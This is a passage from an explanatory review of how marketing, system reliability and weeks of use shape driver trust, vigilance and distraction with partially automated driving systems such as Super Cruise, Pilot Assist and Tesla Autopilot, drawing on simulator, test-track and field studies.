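The researchers also maintain that neither version contained false information, which is disputable. The AutonoDrive guide called Super Cruise "a powerful self-driving feature" and an "autonomous driving technology", but the study's introduction reserves "self-driving" for Levels 3 to 5. So the experiment compares a cautious description with an enthusiastic one that also puts the system in the wrong category. The DriveAssist text warned against hand-held devices but the matching AutonoDrive passage did not, which may explain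 some of the difference over phones.

Singer and Jenness summarise three studies of names alone, which fill part of the gap. Abraham and colleagues (2017) found that a system's name can influence how people expect responsibility to be divided between driver and system. In a survey by Nees (2018), consumers associated "Autopilot", the name of Tesla's system, with higher levels of automation than the names of comparable products. Teoh (2020) found that people were more likely to consider various non-driving activities safe with a system called Autopilot than with competing systems under other names. Surveys like these come closer to isolating the effect of the name, but they record opinions, and someone who says texting would be safe may not text when using the system.

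After their drive, 42% of AutonoDrive participants thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of DriveAssist participants. Yet the AutonoDrive group still overestimated the system more than the DriveAssist group did. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading. That is possible, but the comparison is between groups, so the participants who found the name misleading may not be the ones who overestimated the system.

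In *Autonowashing*, Liza Dixon (2020) adapted the word "greenwashing" to name the gap between how companies and the media present vehicle automation and what it can do. Dixon argues that the public's lack of awareness of this gap is among the most critical problems for trust and safe use. The paper uses case studies to document the gap, but experiments are needed to measure its size and effects.

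The term is useful because it covers more than advertising. Singer and Jenness report that when researchers questioned car salespeople from six brands around Boston without identifying themselves, many of the salespeople gave inadequate or inaccurate accounts of safety-critical systems. Online videos reach far more people. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) report in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* that a YouTube search for "Tesla Autopilot" returned about 204,000 results, the vast majority not from Tesla. One near the top showed a driver playing cards while the system was on. Even if a carmaker words its own advertising carefully, its buyers may have watched that video.

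The term "autonowashing" fits marketing for lane-change features only loosely. "It changes lanes for you" accurately describes what the car can do but leaves out the driver's part. Comparing the claim with the car's abilities would not reveal that omission.

### Do altered expectations change how people drive?

Russell and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute designed a study to separate what drivers are told from what the car can do. They modified a 2015 Infiniti so that its steering could work at two levels. At the higher level, the car stayed centred in its lane and handled most curves. At the lower level, it wandered from one side of the lane to the other at intervals and couldn't get round curves without help.

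They then told 96 drivers either that they "may need to intervene in rare circumstances" or that they "will likely need to intervene". The description matched the car for only half the drivers. Everyone drove 36 miles on public roads, then made repeated runs on a closed track, some while texting or watching a video.

On public roads, drivers who had been led to expect more had about three times the odds of having both hands off the wheel for most of a 15-second sample, whichever steering level they had. The true effect could be very small or very large (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3). Drivers never let go in 63 of 144 samples under one description and 66 of 144 under the other, almost the same number. High expectations may therefore have led drivers who did let go to keep their hands off the wheel for longer, without leading more drivers to let go.

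On the public road, the description had no significant effect on how long drivers looked away from the road. On the track, it had an effect only in the more capable car, where drivers who had been promised good performance looked away for about 6 percentage points more of the time than those who had been warned, or roughly one extra second in every 15. The same promise brought no significant increase in the less capable car. Its drivers could feel it wandering in the lane, which seems to have cancelled the effect of the promise.

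On the seventh run, each driver faced an unexpected event. For some, an experimenter in the back seat used a hidden steering wheel to steer the car over the edge of its lane. For others, the car ahead swerved aside to reveal a much slower one. Drivers with high expectations were more likely to have their hands off the wheel just before the event, but they took no longer than the others to resolve the situation. Several drivers who were watching the road didn't brake when the slow car appeared, and said they wanted to "see what the car would do".

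That last reaction matters for lane changes because the drivers were paying attention. They saw the hazard but gave the system a chance to deal with it. A driver who does the same when the car starts to move towards an occupied gap may have too little time left to intervene.

A German simulator study by Körber and colleagues (2018) found stronger effects. According to Singer and Jenness, the researchers gave people introductions designed to raise or lower their trust in a Level 3 system. The group whose trust had been raised looked away for longer, responded more slowly to an urgent takeover and was more likely to crash. But Level 3 users are allowed to look away, so an introduction could change where they look much more than it could with partial driving automation. For partial automation, both road studies found that descriptions affect what drivers do with their hands, but they do not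 establish that descriptions alone make drivers watch the road less.

### What follows for lane-change wording

Neither road study tested a description of lane changes, and neither car could change lanes by itself. When the driver of the Infiniti used the indicator, the automatic steering was suspended so that the driver could change lanes by hand. The 2018 version of Super Cruise also left lane changes to the driver. Any conclusion about "it changes lanes for you" is therefore an inference from how people respond to other descriptions.

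The AAA Foundation's question about changing lanes to pass a slower vehicle is the closest to a direct test. Before driving, only 9% of AutonoDrive participants and 7% of the others expected the system to handle this, a difference that was not significant. Enthusiastic material did not convince people that the car could perform a manoeuvre it was incapable of. The question was awkward, though, because participants were asked whether the system would keep the car in its lane while the car was changing lanes.

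Together with the answers about vehicles at the sides, this suggests that participants learned fairly well which manoeuvres the car could perform but overestimated what it could detect. If so, buyers who read marketing copy about lane changes are more at risk of overestimating what the car can detect than of misunderstanding what it does. They may reason that a car that moves into the next lane must be able to tell whether anyone is there, so they don't need to look.

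On a car that does change lanes, that reasoning is partly right, which makes it harder to correct than the mistakes in the experiment. The 2018 Cadillac didn't respond to vehicles beside it at all, so its drivers were wrong. Today's cars do monitor the next lane, as GM tells buyers of Super Cruise. Drivers are right to believe this, but wrong if they treat the car's check as a replacement for their own.

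Being told that a car changes lanes could also make some drivers more alert, because moving towards other traffic is more unsettling than staying in lane. Neither study recorded whether drivers looked in the mirrors before a lane change, so the idea that advertising affects these checks remains a reasonable guess.

### Don't owners learn from use?

One objection is that advertising stops mattering once people own the car, because a few weeks on the motorway should teach them more than any brochure. There is good evidence that this can happen. Singer and Jenness describe a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013) in which 51 people used adaptive cruise control on three trips over six weeks. Some had read an accurate description of the system, some had read one that left out possible problems, and others had read one that included problems that didn't exist. With experience, all three groups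 moved towards a correct understanding. Those whose description had left out problems ended up trusting the system least, so carmakers also have a selfish reason not to oversell.

In the AAA Foundation's study, by contrast, DriveAssist participants became significantly more confident on five of the eight collision questions after about half an hour with the system, while AutonoDrive participants did not change significantly on any. The groups then differed on only three questions, mainly because the DriveAssist group, which had been more cautious, had caught up. The share of DriveAssist participants who wrongly expected the car to slow for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

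Singer and Jenness offer the plausible explanation that almost nothing on the drive could have proved anyone wrong, and that a smooth trip left drivers with a good impression, which they extended to situations they hadn't encountered. This fits another study they cite, in which Beggiato and colleagues (2015) had 15 drivers use adaptive cruise control on ten real trips over two months. Learning and trust levelled off after the fifth trip, or about three and a half hours of driving, and limitations that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their understanding of the system.

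Drivers correct their mistaken beliefs about a system when they see it fail. The wandering Infiniti showed its weakness every few minutes, but a missed vehicle in the next lane is much rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that a car makes 20 lane changes a week and its sensors miss an approaching vehicle once in 5,000 changes. Its owner would wait almost five years, on average, for the first miss. Until then, every change would seem to confirm that the car checks the lane well enough on its own.

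Watching someone else use the system doesn't help much either. Among the AAA Foundation's participants, those who had seen a live demonstration kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had watched the video. The demonstration group was also the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds when the system handed back control. A dealer's test drive in clear weather would probably have a similar effect.

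The objection also assumes that drivers see the advertising before they learn from using the system, but software updates can reverse that order. Ford's 2025 notice describing lane changes "when the path is clear" was for people who already owned the car, and whose vehicles might have received the new software over the air. Such an owner may have used BlueCruise for months without it ever changing lanes, so before the first automated lane change they have only the company's description to rely on.

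## Why does a reliable system make its driver less watchful?

A reliable car seldom fails, so its driver sees little reason to keep checking it. Psychologists have offered several explanations for why drivers become less watchful, most of them based on work with radar operators, plant controllers and pilots. The differences matter because a remedy for a driver whose alertness has faded may do nothing for one who is wide awake and expects the car to brake.

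### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched, despite long training and strong motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that in his tests with a simulated display, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of this decline, known as the "vigilance decrement", occurred in the first 15 minutes.

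The decline may occur because observers get worse at telling a signal from its background, or because they start to want stronger evidence before they report one. According to the same chapter, many experiments support the second explanation, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. People who were given frequent signals at the start also continued to do better than those who started with rare ones, even when both groups later faced the same rate. If drivers behave similarly, owners whose cars perform perfectly in the first month will be worse at noticing later failures than owners whose cars often needed correction early on.

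Researchers have found a similar decline in automated driving. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They rated the work as demanding and stressful. In a related study reported by Rice Magazine, drivers detected at best about 88% of hazards even in the first ten minutes.

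Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues studied this on real roads with a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan (*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*). Drivers' responses to a detection task worsened more over time with partial automation on than in manual driving, which makes the dullness of long drives a less likely explanation for the decline.

However, the half-hour figure is a poor guide to when a particular driver will stop checking mirrors, because noticing a motorcycle in the mirror is a different task from responding to a test signal. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance tasks and the tasks that researchers use to study vigilance in driving. Real traffic also gives drivers more to look at than a radar screen does.

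### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described fading alertness as one part of a larger problem in industrial plants and on flight decks (*Ironies of Automation*, 1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. Operators must also check a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than they do.

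Bainbridge argued that such checking may be impossible in any strict sense. If a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't follow each decision and can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. A driver has the same problem when the car picks a gap. The driver sees a few vehicles in a mirror, while the car calculates distances and closing speeds, so they may reach different answers without the driver knowing why.

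To take over, a driver also needs to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. Someone driving by hand builds up a similar feel for the traffic by checking the mirrors, and may know that a fast van has been gaining for the past half minute. A driver supervising the system who first looks when the indicator starts has about three seconds to find the van and work out its speed.

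Bainbridge was also concerned that plant operators lose manual skill when they stop using it. This applies less well to cars, because most drivers still steer by hand on ordinary streets every day. They may keep their skill at changing lanes and lose only the habit of checking when the car steers.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most operator training. Carmakers sell such systems to people who may get no training at all.

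### Complacency when performance never varies

Bainbridge reasoned mainly from industrial practice. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested part of the idea in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), using 24 adults and a simple flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and managed fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges for faults. They knew that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

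Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The computer detected 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and nine (56.25%) at low reliability. For some participants the reliability stayed the same throughout, and for others it alternated between high and low each block.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 that followed. Participants whose automation varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

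Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference to complacency within the constant group. People whose computer missed seven faults in every block became about as complacent as those whose computer missed two. So constant reliability, rather than high reliability, made people complacent, although with so few participants the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the level. A lane-change system that works every time is both highly reliable and constant, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a carmaker could separate the two.

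*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported on 40 people, who appear to include the original 24. The effect emerged after about 20 minutes, but only when people had other tasks. People who only had to watch the gauges detected faults very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

This condition suggests that complacency depends partly on how people divide their limited attention. A phone competes with the road for attention, but legitimate driving tasks also compete with each other during a lane change, because a driver can't look over a shoulder and watch the lorry ahead at the same time. A driver who trusts the car to check the next lane may always watch the lorry instead of looking over a shoulder.

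### Trust that matches what the system can do

John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), called trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do, so both over-trust and excessive distrust are failures of calibration. They also asked how well people's trust reflects the difference between good and poor performance, and whether people trust a particular function or the whole machine. A driver who trusts the car to spot a motorcycle because it has held its lane smoothly for an hour is extending trust in one function to another.

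Drivers need feedback to judge how far to trust the system, and they lose much of it when they stop checking. A driver who looks in the mirror before each lane change can notice when the car pulls out uncomfortably close to another vehicle, and trust the system a little less.

Mica Endsley (2017), who studies how operators keep track of their surroundings, calls the general problem the "automation conundrum": the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, lists Endsley's reasons for lower awareness in automated driving, including poor vigilance, over-reliance, low mental engagement and too little information about the system.

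Despite this conundrum, better automation can still make driving safer. Suppose that a car mishandles one lane change in 1,000 and its driver catches 90% of the errors, leaving one uncaught error in 10,000 changes. An improved version mishandles one in 10,000, but its more relaxed driver catches only half. Uncaught errors are then halved, to one in 20,000, although the car makes only a tenth as many errors. If the first driver had been catching 99% of errors, the same improvement would have made uncaught errors five times as common. The outcome depends on how fast watchfulness falls as reliability rises, which can't be determined from the car's specifications.

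### Eyes on the hazard, hands on the wheel

Some drivers of the modified Infiniti saw the hazard but waited for the car to act, whereas these accounts mostly assume that drivers fail to notice it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the same reaction in three experiments on a Swedish test track. The researchers all worked for Volvo Cars, and the 106 participants were Volvo Cars employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation.

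Each participant supervised a modified Volvo for half an hour as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. In the first experiment, the Volvo braked by itself. The researchers gave those 30 drivers only brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

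In the other two experiments, the Volvo neither braked nor warned the driver. The 76 drivers were reminded whenever they looked away too much. Sixteen had read a short manual about the system's limits, and the other 60 had taken a half-hour class, which explained that the car might not detect objects in the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of these 76 drivers second by second. All but one had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to. Requiring hands on the wheel did not make drivers steer sooner.

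Crashes were much more clearly linked to trust. Of the 46 drivers who had reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 low-trust drivers did. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. Of those who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, and one explained that they had not intervened "because I trusted the car".

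Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers act when what they see differs enough from what they predicted. An obstacle that grows quickly in the windscreen alarms a driver who doesn't expect the car to brake by itself. A driver who does expect this predicts that the obstacle will stop growing after a while, so it has to get closer before anything seems wrong.

The link with trust is probably weaker than the 21-to-none split implies, because drivers rated their trust after the event. A driver who had just failed to brake may have reported high trust to explain it, while one who had just had to intervene had a reason to report less. Participants also knew they were in a study, with two researchers in the back seat. Expectation was not the only factor either. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during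 the preceding half hour.

In the second experiment, the car also made a movement closer to a lane change. After 15 minutes it slowly drifted into the lane to its left and stayed there for several seconds unless the driver steered back. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, which may have seemed harmless because the track was empty. But a driver who has learned that the car changes lanes by itself has even more reason to assume that a sideways movement is intentional.

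### What can 43 clean lane changes prove?

Drivers in such experiments build their trust on about half an hour of faultless driving. Simple arithmetic shows how little a faultless record of ordinary length can establish. Suppose that a car mishandles each lane change with the same probability p, and that one change does not affect the next. The chance of n clean changes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would still occur one time in 20, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

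**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Clean lane changes in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible | Time needed at 20 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Half a week |
| 43 | 6.7% | About two weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 15 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly three years |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | About 29 years |

The figure of 43 lane changes comes from a study of where drivers look during them. A driver who has seen that many without a failure may feel that the car has proved itself, but the record alone is compatible with an average of one failure in every fifteen changes. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take longer than the car would last.

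Even this overstates how much evidence the driver has, because changes into a clear lane don't test whether the car can detect a vehicle. If a vehicle is approaching in one of every ten changes, 43 changes include about four tests, and the upper bound on the probability that the car misses a vehicle is 53%. A software update may also change the system, in which case part of the driver's record no longer applies.

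Drivers also have other grounds for trust. Most people assume that a carmaker wouldn't sell a system that fails once in 15 lane changes, and they are probably right. A manufacturer can also pool its customers' records, and 1,500 drivers making 20 changes a week would produce 30,000 weekly. Such data could justify a great deal of trust if the company recorded failures reliably and published them. But the feeling of safety that grows during a driver's commute comes from a much smaller sample.

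### A model of trust and reliance

Some engineers want cars to estimate their drivers' trust and respond to it, for example by giving an over-trusting driver an earlier warning. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, proposed a model simple enough to fit to one person from a few minutes of driving. It tracks trust, perceived risk and mental workload, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates them every second. For trust, the rule is:

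**next trust = a × current trust + b × road complexity + c**

In this rule, a is the share of current trust that carries over, and b is the effect of road complexity, which is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Outside construction zones, trust settles at c ÷ (1 − a). With illustrative values of 0.99 for a and 0.007 for c, it settles at 0.7, and any gap between current trust and that level halves about every 69 seconds. Perceived risk and workload follow the same rule with their own values of a, b and c.

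The model then predicts that the driver will have the automation on if trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough, or workload is high enough, with each driver having their own threshold for each. Each of these three states has three parameters, which together with the three thresholds makes 12 per driver.

Jeevanandam and Jain fitted it to data from 16 people aged 19 to 31 who used a simulated Level 3 car. The automation never made a mistake, but participants weren't told this. They could turn it on and off, and they rated their trust, risk and workload when the simulation paused at junctions. Trust generally changed slowest and perceived risk fastest. In construction zones, trust tended to fall while risk and workload rose.

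The model was right about whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. But drivers don't switch very often, so the fitted model for one driver was right 90% of the time without ever predicting a switch. A harder test used the first half of a drive to predict the second, for the seven drivers whom the model had fitted best. The model was right more than 80% of the time for four of them, and it correctly predicted all three takeovers by one of those four. For two others, it was right only 36% and 41% of the time.

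For a Level 2 driver, the model's larger gap is that it omits both the driver's attention and the automation's behavior. "Reliance" here means only that the automation is on, whether or not the driver is watching. The trust equation has no term for what the automation does, so a flawless lane change and a near miss would have the same effect on predicted trust. The model can describe how one person's trust varies with the road, but not how a series of successful lane changes makes a driver complacent.

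### Could looking away be sensible?

Checking a reliable system less often may be reasonable, though the discussion so far has treated it as a fault. Attention is limited, and a person who checks a dependable machine as often as an undependable one wastes some of it. Observers in vigilance experiments often just become more reluctant to report rare signals, which fits this view because they may have correctly judged how unlikely a signal is. Nobody can call a driver complacent without knowing how much checking the system's failure rate warrants.

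*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation like the one Parasuraman and colleagues used. The best pattern was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so high reliability did not justify looking less in that task. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently compared with that pattern, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

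Whether a driver can justify skipping the mirror check before an automated lane change depends on the value of the time it takes. Suppose a crash would cost $50,000, a glance would prevent half of the crashes that the car's own check would allow, and the driver values time at $25 an hour. A one-second glance then costs about 0.7 cents, so it is worth making unless the car would cause a crash in fewer than about one lane change in 3.6 million. This calculation ignores the risk of taking the eyes off the road ahead, which may be the main drawback of a glance in heavy traffic. But it suggests that a reliable system could justify watching less closely during long stretches in one lane well before it justified skipping the mirror check.

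Experiments could vary the system's reliability and the danger of looking away to test whether drivers check less as a sensible way to save effort or because their attention lapses. Sensible drivers should check more when the system is less reliable, which the constant-reliability group in the 1992 experiment did not clearly do. They should also look more in dense traffic than on an empty road, and quickly resume checking after a near miss. If rewarding drivers for spotting hazards restores detection, they had been choosing not to look; if it doesn't, their alertness has probably declined. Field trials that follow drivers for weeks can also compare, for each driver, looking away while the car stays in its lane with failing to check when it is about to leave it.

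## How does drivers' attention change over weeks of use?

Drivers tend to do other things at the wheel more often with partial automation on than when they drive by hand. The evidence that this increases from week to week is weaker. Most of it comes from trials in which researchers lent a few people a car for a month and filmed them, and nearly all of it concerns driving within a lane.

### A month with a Volvo

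The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, ran the best-known trials with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten volunteers who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts watched video of the drivers for two signs of disengagement: handling a phone or the car's electronics, and having both hands off the wheel. Both became more likely the longer drivers used Pilot Assist. Drivers using only adaptive cruise control were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

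The figures people usually quote from this trial are out of date. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that the likelihood of disengagement more than doubled over the month, and that drivers were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. The researchers then found errors in their video coding. After recoding all the Volvo footage, they raised the two figures to more than 3 times and 17 times. They dropped a second group of ten drivers, who had used a Range Rover, because that footage had not gone through the same checks.

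The correction describes the 17 as a comparison with the start of the trial, but a later analysis of the same ten drivers suggests that it is again a comparison with manual driving. In that analysis, the drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month, compared with 0.6% in manual driving. The statistical model estimated that the odds were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 88. The ten drivers had only about an hour of analysed Pilot Assist driving between them in those two weeks, so the 6.2% is less than four minutes of hands-off driving.

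### Did the rise repeat?

That later analysis, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), covers three groups who drove the same two Volvos around Boston between 2016 and 2019. Group A is the original ten drivers, so only Group B (ten drivers) and Group C (nine drivers) can show whether the result repeats.

The preprint *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) gives the full figures. Analysts looked second by second at motorway driving above 25 mph (40 km/h) and measured the share of time drivers spent holding or using a phone, operating the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects. The table gives these shares and the amount of Pilot Assist driving they are based on.

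| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Group B's drivers began more cautiously with Pilot Assist than without it, but the share of time they spent on other tasks also rose, more than tripling. The whole increase came from tasks such as eating and grooming. They used phones and screens less in the second half than in the first, and they almost never took both hands off the wheel.

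Group C showed no rise in distraction because its drivers were busy with something else for about a third of their Pilot Assist time from the beginning. Distraction therefore rose over time in only one of the two new groups, and neither showed a clear increase in taking both hands off the wheel.

IIHS's public summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), states that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. This matches the results from the second half of the month, although the difference on this combined measure was statistically significant only for Group B. In the first half, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on.

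The short driving time in the table is a bigger problem than the small number of drivers. Group B's result for the last two weeks rests on roughly 36 minutes of Pilot Assist driving by ten people, so the 24.7% comes to about nine minutes. A few long episodes, such as eating breakfast, could account for much of that. For Group A, the model's estimated odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 3.3 times as high in the second half as in the first, but the interval runs from 0.96 to 11.2, which narrowly includes no change.

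### Weeks are a poor measure of experience

Group C differed from the others in several ways. Its members all drove at least 100 miles a week on motorways. Their cars had received two software updates, which kept the automatic steering on for more of the time and made the hands-on warnings more urgent. Groups A and B heard an introduction that emphasised the system's limits, while Group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate the system. The AAA Foundation's participants became more confident after a similar emphasis on benefits, so the introduction may have mattered here too, but the trial can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

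The simplest explanation may be that Group C used the system far more. Its drivers averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks of analysed driving, while those in Groups A and B averaged 16 to 18 minutes over the whole month. If attention changes with hours of use, Group C could have gone through the same change within days, before the researchers' first comparison point. In Beggiato and colleagues' earlier study of adaptive cruise control, learning and trust levelled off after about three and a half hours. Groups A and B had far less use than that, but a car owner with a motorway commute would pass it within a week or two.

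### Studies that found no such rise

A much larger trial points the other way. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent ten cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The cars were Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes, Tesla and Volvo models, all with automatic steering and speed control. Participants drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both features on. They often did things unrelated to driving, but about as much with the automation on as off. The researchers also found no statistical link between the automation and the rate of crashes and near-crashes. There were five crashes and 66 near-crashes.

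This result comes from 120 drivers and deserves at least as much weight as the Volvo trials, but it doesn't rule out a gradual change. Group A was less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first half of the month and slightly more distracted in the second. An average over all four weeks would largely hide such a pattern. The cars also date from when automatic steering was less capable, and drivers who often have to correct a car have less opportunity to do anything else.

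The type of road may also matter. Reagan and colleagues describe a study in which McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023) tested drivers on the same routes before and after six weeks with a partially automated car. After the six weeks, mental workload was still higher with the automation on than in manual driving. It had fallen since the first test only on the simpler motorway, which suggests that drivers relax on roads where they have little to do.

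In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, participants completed five drives in a city setting. They kept their eyes off the road about 20% of the time, with no significant change across the drives. However, they looked at the instrument display more as the drives went on, especially if they had run into the system's limits. Five drives are too few to show how attention changes over months of ownership.

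### Does attention fall at once?

Morando and colleagues (2021) studied 16 Tesla owners and found that their attention fell as soon as they switched Autopilot on, rather than gradually. They then looked away from the road more often and for longer, and more often drove with both hands off the wheel. Reagan and colleagues point out that they did this much more than the people who had borrowed Volvos.

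This is consistent with a change over weeks, because the two findings concern different spans of time. The owners already knew their cars. Someone who has learned over several months that the car copes well on the motorway can apply that lesson within seconds of switching on the automation. A borrower on the second day has not yet learned this.

Part of the immediate fall may also come from when drivers choose to use the system. *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (Wu, 2026) describes an analysis by Zhao and Gershon in which drivers' behaviour, the car's movement and the surrounding conditions had all begun to change several seconds before control passed between driver and car. A driver who has already decided to eat, for example, may wait for a quiet stretch of road before turning on Autopilot, which would make eating easier.

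*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation, starting from their first day with a 2020 Tesla Model 3 that they drove for a month. In total, they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention reminders, 98% of which ended at the first and mildest stage.

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of these mild reminders rose by 26% per mile driven with Autopilot, while the rate of reminders that escalated to a stronger warning fell by 64%. The share of time drivers spent on tasks unrelated to driving around the mild reminders also rose by about 9 percentage points. Some drivers had adapted to the reminders while remaining distracted. In 2026, the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, called the findings "extremely concerning".

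The data on where these drivers looked are less alarming than the rest, because the share of time they spent looking at the road and mirrors around the mild reminders hardly changed. From week one to week four, the share spent glancing down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, but the share spent looking at the car's central screen fell by 8. New owners have a lot to find on a Tesla's screen, so some of the early screen time was probably spent learning to use it.

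A reminder is also a poor sign of inattention in this car, because Autopilot at the time monitored attention only by force on the steering wheel. About half of the mild reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues examined only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side, so their study doesn't show how attention changed over whole trips. Drivers also differed greatly. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked a driver out for the rest of a trip after they failed to respond.

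### Hands-free driving with a camera

Super Cruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, so results from older hands-on systems may not apply to it. In *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer followed 14 people who each drove a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise for a month. Over 5,514 miles, they found 265 disengagements, where the system stopped steering or switched off completely, and analysed 187 of them in detail.

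In the ten seconds before the automation switched off, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time and directed about 80% of their glances at the road. Afterwards, the share of glances at the road fell to 69%, while the share at the instrument display rose from 6% to 24%, presumably because drivers were trying to find out what had happened. Glances at the road took 6.1 seconds on average to start recovering, during which a car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 186 metres. Drivers with no hands on the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it.

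When drivers looked away from the road, the probability that they looked next at a mirror or side window also fell, from 0.28 before a switch-off to 0.18 afterwards. A warning can draw a driver's attention to the display just when the driver needs to know what is alongside the car.

In 89% of these switch-offs, the car kept controlling its speed, and Super Cruise keeps centering the car until the driver actively steers, so the change was less abrupt than "switch-off" may suggest. The researchers pooled data from the whole month, so the results don't show whether attention changed from week to week. The results also cover only the seconds around a switch-off, which may not be typical of the rest of the drive.

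### What thousands of owners' cars recorded

GM and the University of Michigan have collected data from far more cars than any filmed trial, but without video. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, covers data transmitted by 2,642 customers' Cadillacs between February 2020 and April 2021. The owners used Super Cruise for 1.7 million miles, in about 304,000 separate periods, half of which lasted less than 2.6 minutes.

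The paper's results section reports that 47% of the periods included at least one attention reminder. The summary gives 57%, probably by mistake, because the results section uses that figure for periods in which the driver steered by hand. At 47%, there was at least one reminder for roughly every 11 minutes of hands-free driving. Drivers resolved 91% of the reminders before the system escalated.

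That 91% shows only that the camera detected attention, which does not prove that drivers were quickly back on task. Some reminders also went to drivers who had done nothing wrong, because the system issues one when it cannot reliably track the eyes or head. Of the cars that had used Super Cruise, 32% locked the driver out of it for the rest of a trip at least once, a large share for a measure reserved for drivers who seem not to respond.

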